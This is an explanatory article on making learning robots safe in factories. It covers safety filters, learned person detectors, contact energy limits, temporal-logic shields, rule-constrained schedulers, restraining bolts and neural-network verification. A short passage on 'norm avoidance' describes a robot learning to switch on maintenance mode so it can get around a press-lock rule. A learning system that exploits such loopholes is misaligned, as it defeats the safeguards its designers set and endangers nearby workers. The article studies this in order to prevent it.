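Thumm and colleagues also ran the trained policies on a real six-joint Schunk arm. They report smoother movements and fewer interventions with the proactive methods, but the percentages come from simulation.

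### An unfenced motor line in South Korea

The robot maker Neuromeka ran a related test on a working production line in its own factory in Pohang. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot that inserts three power cables into an electric motor and solders them. The gap between cable and hole is only 0.3 to 0.6 millimetres. All of the researchers work for Neuromeka.

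The robot ran without a fence for 5 hours and 10 minutes, not counting three stoppages for a jammed solder feeder and cables the operator had forgotten to load. It produced 108 motors and completed 322 of 324 cable operations (99.4 percent). In both failures, a vibrating black cable slipped briefly into place, and the software registered the insertion as complete too early. Each motor has only one black cable, so two motors needed repair and the success rate per motor was 98.1 percent.

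The robot learned to insert cables and position the soldering iron by imitating people. Another network guided it when it picked up a motor, using training examples that people had recorded by moving the arm around its target. Conventional programs handled the rest. Kim and colleagues had tried reinforcement learning on the real robot, including the human-in-the-loop method from the memory-card experiment, but gave it up because exploration repeatedly damaged soldering tips and cables, the operator had to intervene often, and the policies frequently settled on poor solutions.

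A filter that stops the arm for people would not have prevented that damage, because it does not check how hard a cable presses against a circuit board. But an imitation policy does not need a different filter to protect the people on the line, because the Munich proof applies to any policy, regardless of how it was trained.

The bigger difference is how the Neuromeka robot detects people. A laser scanner measures the workspace, and ten times a second a neural network estimates which parts contain an obstacle. If it finds one in the zone around the arms, the robot makes a protective stop. If it finds one only in an outer zone, which extends 30 to 60 centimetres beyond the table, the robot slows to 70 percent of its normal speed. A person moving at 2 metres per second could cross the narrowest part of the outer zone in 0.15 seconds, which leaves time for only one or two updates.

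### When the safety monitor is itself a neural network

The Munich proof assumes that measured positions are accurate to within a known error. At Neuromeka, a neural network detects whether a person is present, and there is no proof that it will detect every hand. Kim and colleagues describe the monitor as a research prototype, not a certified safety system. Certifying learned safety components also raises legal questions.

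The training data give some reason for caution, because the network must detect people but never trained on real scans of them. In simulation, moving boxes of random sizes stood in for people. The network then trained on less than eight minutes of real scans of the working robot with nobody nearby. These scans reduced false alarms by teaching it to ignore cables and tubes that it had mistaken for obstacles.

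The robot also ignores very small obstacles, because it stops only if the network marks more than 0.1 percent of the stop zone as occupied. With the published dimensions, that is nine 5-centimetre cubes, or a little over a litre. A hand and forearm would normally take up more than that, but a few fingertips might not.

There are still good reasons to use a learned monitor. Kim and colleagues first tried a conventional distance rule, but it often misclassified the clutter around the table as people. The network can also estimate what is in places hidden from the scanner, such as behind the arm. The monitor is not the only protection, because the robot also stops when it detects a collision. A factory would still need to measure how often the monitor misses a person, since the 322 successful cable operations did not measure this.

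### When contact is allowed

Safety standards for robots describe two ways to protect people nearby. Under *speed and separation monitoring*, the robot must stop before anyone can touch it. The first Munich filter works this way. Under *power and force limiting*, the robot may touch a person if the contact is gentle enough not to cause pain or injury.

Thumm, Althoff and others later developed SARA shield, a filter for the gentler kind of contact. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) explains that the filter first works out whether the arm could trap part of the body against something or only push it away. Trapping is more dangerous, so the permitted force is much lower. The filter then verifies that the arm's kinetic energy stays below the limit for the part of the body it might hit. The paper reports that robots can work considerably faster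 with this filter than with existing methods.

Kim and colleagues used the SARA limits to assess their own robot. At the reduced speed, the faster arm had a peak energy of 0.295 joules. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so the same arm would have about 0.60 joules at full speed:

| Part of the body | Energy limit | At 70% speed | At full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.11 J | Over | Over |
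| Hand | 0.49 J | Within | Over |
| Lower arm | 1.30 J | Within | Within |
| Upper arm | 1.50 J | Within | Within |
| Chest | 1.60 J | Within | Within |

A blow to the hand therefore stays within the limit only if the robot has already slowed down, which depends on the neural network detecting the person. If the network fails to detect a hand, the arm could hit it with about 20 percent more energy than the limit allows.

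The face is at risk even at the reduced speed. Kim and colleagues consider contact with the face unlikely because the robot works between 90 and 120 centimetres above the floor, but someone who bends down to load parts could put their face in that space. They calculate that slowing to 43 percent of normal speed would bring the energy within the limit for the face.

The analysis covers blunt contact in which the body is free to move away, but not a hand trapped against the table. One of the arms also carries a soldering iron, which can burn someone even when the arm is still.

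### What "provable" assumes

The Munich proof is sound, but it guarantees safety only if several assumptions hold:

- **The sensors locate every part of the body within a known error.** Thumm and Althoff suggest motion capture, which few factories have. In Safety Gym, Thumm and colleagues gave the filter the exact position of every obstacle, because the robot's own sensor could not see one obstacle behind another. The filter can also work with light curtains, which detect that someone has crossed a line, but the robot then has to be more cautious.
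- **People move no faster than the stated limit.** Someone who stumbles or snatches at a falling part may exceed 2 metres per second. At 3 metres per second, a hand would cover 1.2 metres in the 0.4 seconds of the earlier example, instead of 80 centimetres.
- **The arm brakes as the model predicts.** The 2022 proof assumes that it follows the planned path exactly, although Thumm and Althoff cite a method that allows for small deviations. A heavier load or a worn brake could lengthen the stop. An extra tenth of a second gives someone walking at 1.6 metres per second another 16 centimetres.
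- **The final state is harmless.** The proof treats a stopped arm as safe. In the Safety Gym button task, a button could become forbidden while the robot was touching it, so stopping did not prevent a violation, and Thumm and colleagues had to leave the buttons out of the guarantee. A real arm that stops while pressing someone's hand against a table poses a similar problem.
- **The permitted contact is really harmless.** A filter that allows contact also relies on the energy limits and on a correct estimate of the arm's effective mass and speed.

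Engineers can test some of these assumptions, for example by measuring braking distances with the heaviest permitted load or comparing the model with recordings of people at work. Krasowski and colleagues recommend such comparisons, but they cannot show how people will behave in situations the recordings don't cover.

A single number can make a large difference. Neuromeka also tried stop zones that grow and shrink with the arm's speed. The required distance is the sum of five parts, shown here with Neuromeka's values:

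- the distance that the person covers while the robot reacts and stops: 2 × (0.1 + 0.01) = 0.22 metres;
- the distance that the robot covers while it reacts: its speed × 0.1 seconds;
- the robot's braking distance: 0.5 centimetres;
- a safety margin: 21 centimetres;
- an allowance for errors in the positions of the robot and the person: 5.1 centimetres.

The total is about 49 centimetres plus the distance the robot travels in a tenth of a second. But the calculation uses a stopping time of only 0.01 seconds. If the arm needed 0.3 seconds, as in the earlier example, the person's movement alone would add another 58 centimetres.

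### Do such robots stop too often?

Critics often object that safety filters make robots too cautious to be useful. Krasowski and colleagues warn that an overly strict check could leave an automated car standing at the side of the road forever.

Kim and colleagues measured the cost. They recorded the robot and its surroundings while it made ten motors with workers present, then replayed the recordings with different safety rules. The figures show how much longer production would have taken than with no slowdowns or stops at all:

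| Safety rule | Extra production time |
|---|---|
| Fixed slowdown and stop zones, as used on the line | 9% |
| Stop zones that change with the arm's speed | 11% |
| Stop whenever anything is within 20 cm of the table | 23% |

The full run supports the first figure: the robot averaged 172 seconds per motor, about 8 percent more than the 159 seconds it needed without safety pauses.

An experienced worker needs 141 seconds, but a scheduled ten-minute break every hour raises the average to about 169 seconds. Over a full shift, the robot was therefore almost as fast as a person, even with its safety pauses. It also freed the operator to run another machine and test finished motors. Kim and colleagues estimate that this would raise the factory's total output by about 5 percent.

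Part of the time saved compared with the 23 percent rule comes from better detection. The rest comes from accepting the possibility of gentle contact, because the robot keeps moving at 70 percent speed while someone stands just outside the stop zone. A factory that did not trust the energy limits would have to stop the robot more often.

How much stopping for people reduces the arm's performance also depends on how often they come close. At Neuromeka, the operator had to load or unload parts only every 12 to 15 minutes. In the Munich simulation, the person worked at the same bench as the arm, and about 25 percent of the random-goal episodes ran out of time. Thumm and Althoff found that in most of these the person was blocking the way to the goal. A less cautious filter would not have helped in those cases unless it allowed the arm to push the person aside.

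## Obeying rules during learning in a factory for elevator parts

The filter on the Munich arm enforces only the requirement that the arm can always stop before it can touch a person. Factories also have rules about order and conditions, such as "never reach into the press unless it is locked open". To check such a rule, software has to record what has happened and compute what could happen next.

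Researchers at the Shenyang Institute of Automation built ordering rules into a reinforcement learning scheduler so that even its random early decisions would obey them. They tried the scheduler in a factory that makes elevator door headers, the overhead assemblies from which the door panels hang.

### Writing rules about order

Engineers write such rules in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, use three:

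- G(φ), "always", means that φ is true at every step from now on.
- F(φ), "eventually", means that φ is true at one or more future steps.
- φ U ψ, "until", means that φ stays true until ψ becomes true.

A time window after an operator limits the steps it covers. With → for "if … then" and ¬ for "not", an engineer could write these rules for a press:

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| The arm is never inside the press unless the press is locked open | G(inside → locked) |
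| The arm stays out until the press is locked for the first time | ¬inside U locked |
| After every closing signal, the arm gets out within two steps | G(signal → F[0,2] ¬inside) |
| The arm eventually delivers the part | F(delivered) |

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) calls a rule like the first a *safety property*, because a finite recording can prove that the robot broke it. The last rule is a *liveness property*. No finite recording can prove a violation, because the arm might still deliver the part later. Shields mainly enforce safety properties. An arm that never moves obeys the first rule, so the reward has to make it do the work. Adding a deadline turns delivery into a safety property, because the robot has broken the rule if 30 minutes pass without a delivery.

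### A shield for an arm in a press

Suppose an arm can be 0 to 3 levels deep in a press, where 0 means outside. At each time step it can go one level deeper, stay where it is or withdraw one level. After any move, the press may send a closing signal, and it closes two time steps later. The arm must be at level 0 by then.

An engineer can find the safe states by working backwards from the accident. Let c be the number of steps left before the press closes.

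1. At c = 0, only depth 0 is safe.
2. At c = 1, the arm has one move left, so depths 0 and 1 are safe.
3. At c = 2, the arm has two moves left, so depths 0, 1 and 2 are safe.

The safe states are therefore those with a depth of at most c. If the signal comes when the arm is at depth 3, the arm can only withdraw to 2 and then to 1 before the press closes on it. The arm has no advance warning of the signal, so the shield forbids depth 3 whenever a signal could come.

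| Depth | Signal could come | Two steps left | One step left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stay or go deeper | Stay or go deeper | Stay |
| 1 | Any move | Stay or withdraw | Withdraw |
| 2 | Stay or withdraw | Withdraw | Too late |
| 3 | Not allowed | Too late | Too late |

The shield blocks the move to depth 3 from the first training attempt, even though the accident would come two steps later and only if the press sent a signal. A policy that learned from penalties would have to cause an accident before it learned to avoid the move. The shield also lets the arm enter by one step after the signal, because the arm can still get out in time. A shield removes only the moves that could make an accident unavoidable, so an engineer who wants a wider margin has to write it into the rule.

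If the press is locked open, no signal can come, and the arm may go to depth 3. The lock must hold until the arm is back at depth 2, because if a worker could release it at any moment, the shield would have to forbid depth 3.

### The general recipe

Könighofer and colleagues describe the same calculation for any system with a finite number of states:

1. Turn the rule into an automaton, a small machine that remembers as much of the past as the rule requires. For "never enter unless locked", it needs three states: unlocked, locked and violated.
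2. Build a model of the environment, with the robot's actions and everything that the surroundings could do in response. Leave out whatever doesn't affect safety, such as the colour of the part.
3. Combine the two, so that each state records both the physical situation and the state of the rule. Mark the states in which the robot has broken the rule as unsafe.
4. Solve a *safety game*, in which the robot chooses an action and the environment then makes the worst possible reply. Starting with the unsafe states, the algorithm adds every state from which the environment can force the robot into a state already on the list. It repeats this until the list stops growing. All other states are safe.
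5. During learning and in use, permit only actions that lead to a safe state whatever the environment does.

The calculation time grows in proportion to the size of the game, but the game can grow very quickly. In the press example, four depths and four press conditions (no signal, two steps left, one step left and closed) make 16 combinations. Ten such cells that affect one another would have about a trillion. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle billions of states and that real applications may need far more.

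A *pre-shield* masks forbidden actions before the policy chooses, and a *post-shield* replaces an unsafe action after the policy has chosen it. A post-shield works with almost any learning algorithm, but it can make it unclear which action earned a reward. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to the action the robot actually carried out. In the earlier pendulum and drone experiments, however, doing this with action replacement made learning worse.

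In a simulated test by Könighofer and colleagues, a drone had to deliver packages while avoiding a second drone. They designed the shield on the assumption that the second drone was trying to cause a collision. The shielded learner never crashed and needed only a fraction of the training time, because it did not have to learn to avoid collisions. The unshielded learner eventually reached a similar reward, after many crashes. The test grid was small enough for the shield to have a complete model of every possible move.

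### Allowing a small risk

Sometimes no action is safe against whatever might happen next. A gust of wind could always push a drone into a building, and a sensor could fail at any time. A shield that had to rule out all such events would block every action.

A probabilistic shield instead permits an action only if the robot could still keep its probability of reaching an unsafe state within the next h steps at or below ε. The limit on steps is necessary because even a very unlikely event becomes almost certain if the robot runs for long enough.

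This definition has a weakness, which Könighofer and colleagues illustrate with a robot that takes four steps and can choose a risk-free action or a risky one at each. The risky action leads to an accident 10 percent of the time, and ε is also 10 percent. The shield permits the risky action at the first step, because the robot could choose the risk-free one from then on. By the same reasoning, it permits the risky action at every later step. A robot that takes it all four times has an accident with probability

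1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34

or more than three times the limit. A shield could keep track of the risks already taken, but Könighofer and colleagues point out that such shields are hard to compute and tend to be overly cautious.

They also tested three values of ε on a drone in wind, over a horizon of 20 steps. With ε at 0, the drone took a long detour around a building. With ε at 3 and 5 percent, it flew between the buildings, learned faster and earned more reward than it did with ε at 0 or without a shield. Lower values of ε led to fewer crashes, so whoever sets ε has to decide how many crashes to accept for a shorter route.

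### Mapping a decision onto the allowed ones

The Shenyang researchers took a more direct approach to rules. *Logic-informed reinforcement learning for cross-domain optimization of large-scale cyber-physical systems* (Wan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a learner that schedules work for a group of robots. The learner assigns each job to a robot and sets the parameters of the robot's movement, which determine the job's duration and energy use.

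The main test is a simulated plant that assembles reducers, gearboxes that lower a motor's speed. Each reducer needs five operations in order: placing the bottom shell, fitting a small gear, fitting a large gear, adding the top shell and moving the finished unit to a buffer. The rules cover capacity (which robots are available), the order of operations and the maximum speed of the robots' joints.

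The neural network does not choose an action directly. It produces a short list of numbers, which the software converts into a score for every possible assignment and a preferred set of movement parameters, v. The software then finds an allowed decision in two steps:

1. It picks the assignments with the highest scores among those that satisfy the capacity and ordering rules.
2. It picks the allowed movement parameters x that are closest to v, by minimising ‖x − v‖².

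Suppose that robot B is busy, and a reducer has its bottom shell but no gears yet. The scores below are invented:

| Assignment | Score | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Robot B fits the large gear | 0.9 | No, B is busy and the small gear comes first |
| Robot A fits the large gear | 0.6 | No, the small gear comes first |
| Robot A fits the small gear | 0.4 | Yes |

The software chooses the third assignment despite its low score. If the network also outputs a joint speed of 2.4 radians per second and the limit is 2.0, the robot moves at 2.0. The decision would satisfy the rules even if the network's outputs were random, so the protection works from the first step of training.

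Unlike a shield, this method does not solve a game to look ahead. Wan and colleagues assume that the plant's design always leaves at least one allowed action, which is reasonable for most schedules because a job can usually wait. The same assumption would be dangerous for the press. An arm that moves to depth 3 has not yet broken the rule against being inside a closed press, but if the signal comes, it will soon have no allowed action left. Engineers would have to work out the depth limit first, for example with a safety game, and add it to the rules.

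### Projection compared with penalties

Wan and colleagues compared their scheduler with several other learning methods on an order of 100 reducers and five workcells. In their original form, the other methods could not eliminate rule violations and failed to converge. Wan and colleagues therefore gave each of them a mask that removed forbidden actions, and measured how long each took to reach 95 percent of its final performance:

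| Method | Training episodes |
|---|---|
| Logic-informed reinforcement learning | 22 |
| PDQN with a mask | 181 |
| SAC with a Lagrangian penalty and a mask | 656 |
| CPO with a mask | 948 |

PDQN is designed for decisions that combine choices and numbers. The last two methods also adjust to a safety cost, which may be one reason they are so slow. Since all four had to obey the same rules, the table compares their learning speed, not their safety.

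The clearest test kept the learning algorithm the same and changed only how it handled the rules. With ten reducers and three workcells, the scheduler that mapped its decisions onto allowed ones scored −9.9 and the one that used masking scored −10.5, where higher is better. With 100 reducers and five workcells, the scores were −31.9 and −67.2, so the advantage of mapping was larger on the larger problem.

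Two further simulations, one of traffic lights and one of a charging station for electric vehicles, show violations by the competing methods:

| Method | Traffic rule violations in one hour | Charging violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Logic-informed reinforcement learning | 0 | 0% |
| PDQN | 0 | 24.77% |
| HPPO | 372.8 | 57.34% |

PDQN obeyed the traffic rules but managed traffic poorly. The logic-informed method reduced the average queue by 43.5 percent compared with PDQN and by 38.8 percent compared with HPPO, another method for mixed decisions. In this test, obeying the rules did not make the system less efficient.

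The zeros in the first row result from the method's design, which allows the software to return only decisions that satisfy its rules. They are not evidence about dangers the rules leave out. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that more complex constraints, such as preventing collisions between several robots, could take too long to compute in real time.

This makes it hard to accept their claim that guaranteed rule compliance removes the need for safety cages or hardware interlocks while a policy is still being refined. An interlock prevents a machine from running unless a condition is met, such as its door being shut. The rules for the simulated plant cover jobs, their order and joint speeds, but none concerns a person who walks up to a robot. A factory would still need a fence or something like the Munich filter.

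### The trial in the door-header factory

Wan and colleagues then tried the scheduler in a commercial factory with two parallel lines. Each line has a workcell with two industrial robots and a special assembly machine. For every workpiece, the robots fit a tension-spring bracket and then a door lock, and finally transfer the hanging plate. The scheduler assigned workpieces to the lines and coordinated these three operations.

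The factory ran an order of five workpieces with its existing rule-based scheduler and again with the learned one, using the same equipment and staffing:

| | Existing scheduler | Learned scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish the order | 178.7 s | 132.1 s |
| Electrical energy used by the robots | 312.1 kJ | 178.7 kJ |
| Use of the second line | 66.7% | 100% |

The time fell by 26.1 percent and the energy by 42.7 percent. The figure 178.7 appears as both a time and an amount of energy, which may be a coincidence because the percentages are consistent with both.

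A saving of a quarter of the time is large, but five workpieces are too few to show that it would hold for longer orders. The size of the order may also have increased the saving. If one line made three workpieces and the other made two at the same pace, the second line would be busy for exactly two-thirds of the time, which matches the existing scheduler's figure. With 101 workpieces, a split of 51 and 50 would leave the second line idle for only about 2 percent of the time, so balancing the lines would save much less. Savings from smoother robot movements could still carry over to longer orders.

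To avoid disrupting work, Wan and colleagues trained the scheduler entirely offline, on records of past production, and did not let it explore on the factory floor. In the factory trial, the robots carried out the plans of a finished policy, so the trial did not test learning. The evidence that the method obeys rules while it learns comes from simulation.

Wan and colleagues also recorded constraint checks and interlock states during the trial, but they report results for time, energy and line use. A count of rejected decisions and triggered interlocks would have been more useful for judging safety. Their method also assumes that the rules do not change. If a factory gets new equipment or has to follow new regulations, somebody has to update the rules before the scheduler makes its next decision.

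### Rules imposed by someone else

All of these methods assume that the robot can detect everything the rules mention. In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018) studied a robot without this ability. The name comes from a device in *Star Wars* that limits what a droid can do.

One of their examples is a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. It knows where the guests are, but not who they are, how old they are or what they have already had. Its owner wants it to serve each guest exactly one drink and one snack, and no alcohol to minors. The bolt has its own sensors for identity and age. It follows the rule with an automaton and gives the robot two things:

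- the current state of the automaton, such as "this guest has had a drink but no snack";
- an extra reward when the robot satisfies the rule.

The robot needs the automaton's state because its sensors may not distinguish a guest who wants a first drink from one who has already had a drink. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that the robot can treat this state as one more sensor reading and learn with an ordinary algorithm. The robot does not require information about how the bolt's sensors relate to its own.

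However, a restraining bolt only rewards the robot for obeying a rule and does not block it from breaking the rule. The robot learns to obey "as much as possible", and how closely it does so depends on the size of the reward. If it could earn 10 points by serving extra drinks, it would score higher by breaking the rule when the bolt gave 5 points for obeying, but by obeying when the bolt gave 20. Whoever sets up the bolt therefore needs to know roughly how large the robot's other rewards are. The robot also breaks rules while it learns, so De Giacomo and colleagues assume that it trains in simulation.

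The researchers tested the idea in simulation on a video game, a small educational robot and the party robot, and chose the time limit for each experiment to make sure that the learners would find policies that followed the rules. The learners did find such policies, but because of how the time limits were chosen, the results show only that learning them is possible, not how reliable the learning is.

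### Exceptions and loopholes

Many human rules have exceptions. For example, a rule against opening a press during a cycle should not apply when someone's hand is trapped inside, but it should apply again if the alarm about the hand is only a test.

Researchers who work on *normative agents*, systems designed to follow social or legal norms, try to represent this kind of reasoning. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes a learner by Neufeld and colleagues that puts obeying norms ahead of its main task. After each step, the system labels the robot's situation, then uses definitions of what counts as what to decide whether the robot has broken a norm. For example, a gripper beyond the light curtain could count as being inside the press. The learner uses the result to update its policy.

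Alcaraz's own system, π-NoCCHIO, adds a group of advisers that argue about whether a norm applies. Each adviser represents someone with an interest in the outcome, such as the user or the manufacturer. In the press example, the arguments could be:

- A: the press must stay closed, because a cycle is running.
- B attacks A: someone's hand is trapped.
- C attacks B: the alarm is only a test.

Nothing attacks C, so the system accepts it. C defeats B, so the system accepts A again. Without C, B would defeat A, and the robot could open the press. People can follow this reasoning step by step, which they cannot do with a penalty inside a reward.

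Writing all these arguments by hand would take a lot of work, so Alcaraz also developed an algorithm that extracts them from data. The algorithm is another component that can make mistakes, and Alcaraz lists formal guarantees as future work.

Exceptions also allow what Alcaraz calls *norm avoidance*. Suppose that a robot's arm may not enter the press unless the press is locked, except in maintenance mode. If the robot can switch on maintenance mode, it may learn to do so whenever the lock slows it down. This would defeat the rule's purpose without breaking the rule as written, so penalties for violations would not help. In this case a designer could remove the robot's access to the switch, but other loopholes may be harder to find.

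### Choosing the least bad violation

Rules can also conflict, so that every available action breaks one. Suppose the arm is at depth 2 when the closing signal comes, and the part it is holding gets stuck. One rule forbids being inside the press when it closes, and another forbids dropping a part.

| Action | Arm caught in the press | Part dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Hold on | Yes | No |
| Let go and withdraw | No | Yes |

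Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield cannot exist if no action is safe, and that the practical solution is to relax the requirements. Someone then has to decide which requirement to relax. Counting violations does not help them choose, because each action causes one violation.

A designer could assign a penalty to each violation, say 100 for a trapped arm and 1 for a dropped part. The robot would then drop a part to keep its arm from being trapped, but it would also let its arm be trapped to avoid dropping 101 parts. That may be sensible if only the arm is at risk, but avoiding dropped parts should never justify trapping a person's hand as well.

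A strict ranking prevents this trade. The robot first compares its options by the most important rule and considers the next rule only if the options tie. But strict rankings can be too rigid when outcomes are uncertain. A robot might drop every part it picks up to slightly reduce an accident risk of one in a billion. A designer can avoid this by treating options as equal when their risks differ very little, but then has to decide how small a difference to ignore.

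The rules for preventing collisions at sea show how a ranking works in practice. Krasowski and Althoff translated them into temporal logic for a simulated container ship that learns to navigate. In some encounters a ship has to give way by changing course, and in others it has to keep its course and speed so that the other ship can avoid it. Their ranking has three levels:

1. In an emergency, minimise the risk of collision.
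2. Give way when crossing, meeting head-on or overtaking.
3. Keep course and speed when the other ship has to give way.

The emergency rule comes first because a ship should not hold its course while another ship that ought to give way fails to do so. The crossing rule, with the time limits used in the experiments, looks roughly like this:

G(crossing → F[0 s, 130 s] turn ∧ F[60 s, 200 s] no collision course)

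where ∧ means "and". The turn must be at least 20 degrees, so that the other crew can recognise it. At each decision, a mask restricts the ship to actions that satisfy the rule currently in force. When the ship has to keep its course, only one action remains.

In simulation, the learner always obeyed the formalised rules and never collided, during training or afterwards. Learners without the mask often broke rules and collided even after training, including one whose reward was designed to encourage compliance. The proof does not cover the ship's emergency manoeuvres, because the maritime rules do not define what it means to minimise risk in an emergency. The manoeuvres follow the researchers' own interpretation, and the absence of collisions during them is an experimental result.

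The ranking also works only for two ships. With three, a ship may have to keep its course for one and turn for another, and the maritime rules do not say which obligation comes first. Krasowski and Althoff left such cases out. An engineer could choose an order, but the other ships would have no reason to expect it.

### What if the model is wrong?

A common objection to shields is that a proof about a model offers no protection if the model is wrong. Könighofer and colleagues accept that a shield will not keep the robot out of a dangerous state if the model marks that state as harmless. For example, if a new valve makes the press close after one step instead of two, a shield built on the old model still permits depth 2, where the arm no longer has time to get out.

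One response is to keep checking the model while the robot works. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer use two automatic checks that have their own proofs. The first confirms that the safety proof permits the chosen action. The second compares what happened next with the model's prediction. For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second that accelerates at 2 metres per second squared should cover 11 metres in the next second. If it covers only 9, the model does not describe what is happening.

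As long as the second check succeeds, the learner may choose only permitted actions. If it fails, the learner may try any action. Lifting the restriction may not add danger, because the proof no longer applies at that point and the actions on the permitted list may be as dangerous as the others.

Fulton and Platzer tested this on a simulated car that follows another. They trained one learner with the checks and one without for 100,000 steps, then started each from 12,848 different situations. In half of the tests, the distance between the cars occasionally shrank by a small amount that the model did not predict:

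| | Crashed | Fell too far behind | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, with checks | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Accurate model, no checks | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| 5% unexpected changes, with checks | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| 5% unexpected changes, no checks | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The checks prevented nearly all crashes even when the model was sometimes wrong. But the protected car followed steadily in fewer than 4 percent of cases, because it usually braked so much that it lost the car in front. It avoided crashes mainly by staying far away, which also left room for small errors. When the unexpected changes came half the time, it crashed from 41 starting situations, while a version that tried to return to situations covered by the model crashed from 34.

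Such a check can only detect an error after the world has stopped matching the model. That is soon enough for a press that gets slightly faster every week, if the check is sensitive enough to detect the trend, but too late for an arm at depth 2 when the press suddenly closes after one step. Trying any action would also be a poor response in a factory, where a fixed fallback is usually better. Könighofer and colleagues suggest a predefined action such as braking, or whichever action carries the least risk.

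The other response is to make the model pessimistic from the start. Krasowski and Althoff's emergency check computes a reachable set for the other ship, as the Munich filter does for a person. It assumes only a maximum speed and a maximum acceleration of 0.045 metres per second squared in any direction. Over the 180 seconds that the check looks ahead, a ship could end up as far from its expected position as

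½ × 0.045 × 180² = 729 metres

Such a wide allowance covers many wrong guesses about what the other captain intends, but it can trigger an emergency manoeuvre when the other ship would have passed safely.

The same caution would reduce what the arm can do in the press. If the engineers assume the press might close after one step, the arm may not go past depth 1 unless the press is locked. If they assume the press might close immediately, the arm may not enter it unlocked at all, and the shield enforces exactly the factory's original rule.

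The caution needed depends on how well engineers know the system. Krasowski (2024) observes in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* that a model of the robot itself is often available or can be estimated from recordings, while the movements of other traffic are much more uncertain. A press is easier to model than a ship's captain because engineers can measure its closing time. They can use the shortest measured value with a margin, and measure again whenever someone replaces a valve.

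## Checking a navigation robot's neural network by proof

A shield can keep a robot safe without anyone examining its policy. Engineers can also examine the policy before the robot starts work and, if the network is small enough, prove that it never makes certain mistakes. Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, tried this on 780 policies for a small wheeled robot. All had a success rate of at least 96 percent in training, but only two passed all six checks.

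### The robot and its policies

The robot was a Turtlebot 3, a research platform less than 20 centimetres tall. It had to drive to a target without a map, using seven laser beams that measure distances of up to a metre. The beams are 30 degrees apart and cover the half-circle in front of the robot.

The policy receives the seven distances, plus the direction and distance of the target. It passes these nine numbers through two layers of 16 neurons each and scores three actions: drive forward 5 centimetres, turn left 30 degrees or turn right 30 degrees. The robot takes the action with the highest score. The network has 483 adjustable numbers, which is tiny by current standards.

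At each step, the robot earned reward for getting closer to the target, minus a small penalty for taking time. It gained 1 point for arriving and lost 1 for a collision. Amir and colleagues trained 260 policies with each of three algorithms:

- DDQN learns to estimate how much future reward each action will bring.
- Reinforce adjusts the policy directly, so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely.
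- PPO also adjusts the policy directly, but uses a second network to judge how good each situation is and limits how far one update can change the policy.

The policies also differed in their random starting values and in how long they trained. Their success rates gave no reason to prefer one over another.

### What a verifier looks for

A neural-network verifier is a program that checks whether a trained network can produce a forbidden output when each input stays within a given range. It either finds inputs that produce that output and returns them as a counterexample, proves that no such inputs exist, or runs out of time or memory without an answer.

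Ordinary testing can find counterexamples too, but it can never show that there are none, because there are always more inputs between the ones tested.

For a collision straight ahead, Amir and colleagues gave the verifier roughly this query:

- Range: the front beam measures between 13.5 and 18.5 centimetres, every other beam measures at least 20, and the robot has not yet reached the target.
- Forbidden output: "forward" gets the highest score.

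The robot has room to turn in all these situations, so driving forward is always a mistake. Two similar queries cover an obstacle 30 degrees to the left or right, which the robot's body would still hit if it drove forward.

The other three properties concern endless loops. In one loop, the robot keeps turning right and then left. In the other two, it turns 12 times in the same direction, which brings it back to where it started. The policy always outputs the same action for the same readings, so a robot that returns to its starting position without moving forward will repeat the loop forever.

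### A proof small enough to do by hand

Suppose a network has one input x, the distance to an obstacle in metres, and one output v, the robot's speed towards it in metres per second:

v = 2·ReLU(x − 0.1) − ReLU(x) + 0.05

ReLU is the most common type of artificial neuron in such networks. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The specification is that v never exceeds 0.1 when x is between 0 and 0.2.

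The simplest method works out the range of each part separately:

1. x − 0.1 lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so 2·ReLU(x − 0.1) lies between 0 and 0.2.
2. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 0.2, so −ReLU(x) lies between −0.2 and 0.
3. v is therefore at most 0.2 + 0 + 0.05 = 0.25.

This doesn't prove that the output stays within the limit, because 0.25 is above it. It doesn't reveal a violation either, because no single input can produce 0.25. The first part reaches 0.2 only when x is 0.2, and the second reaches 0 only when x is 0.

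The verifier can get a better answer by splitting the range at x = 0.1, where the first ReLU switches on. On each side the network is just a straight line:

| Range of x | Formula for v | v at the two ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.05 − x | 0.05 and −0.05 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | x − 0.15 | −0.05 and 0.05 |

A straight line is highest at one of its ends, so v never exceeds 0.05. Two short calculations have covered infinitely many inputs.

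### Why splitting becomes expensive

The example needed only one split, because x is never negative and the second ReLU is always on. In general, every ReLU can be on or off, so each one can double the number of cases. The Turtlebot's 32 neurons allow about 4.3 billion combinations. An earlier design for the same task had 64 neurons in each layer, which would allow about 3 × 10³⁸ combinations. Amir and colleagues used 16 neurons per layer, partly because small networks are quicker to check and performed about as well as the larger ones.

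Modern verifiers avoid most of these cases by using *branch and bound*. They first calculate bounds on the output, split only where the bounds are too loose, and drop each branch as soon as its bounds prove it safe. Better bounds mean fewer splits. In the example, ReLU(x − 0.1) never exceeds x/2 for x between 0 and 0.2, so

v ≤ 2·(x/2) − x + 0.05 = 0.05

This proves the property without any split, because a sloping bound preserves the dependence of both parts on the same x. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, which combines bounds of this kind with branch and bound on graphics processors. In large networks, however, small errors in the bounds add up from layer to layer, so the verifier has to split again.

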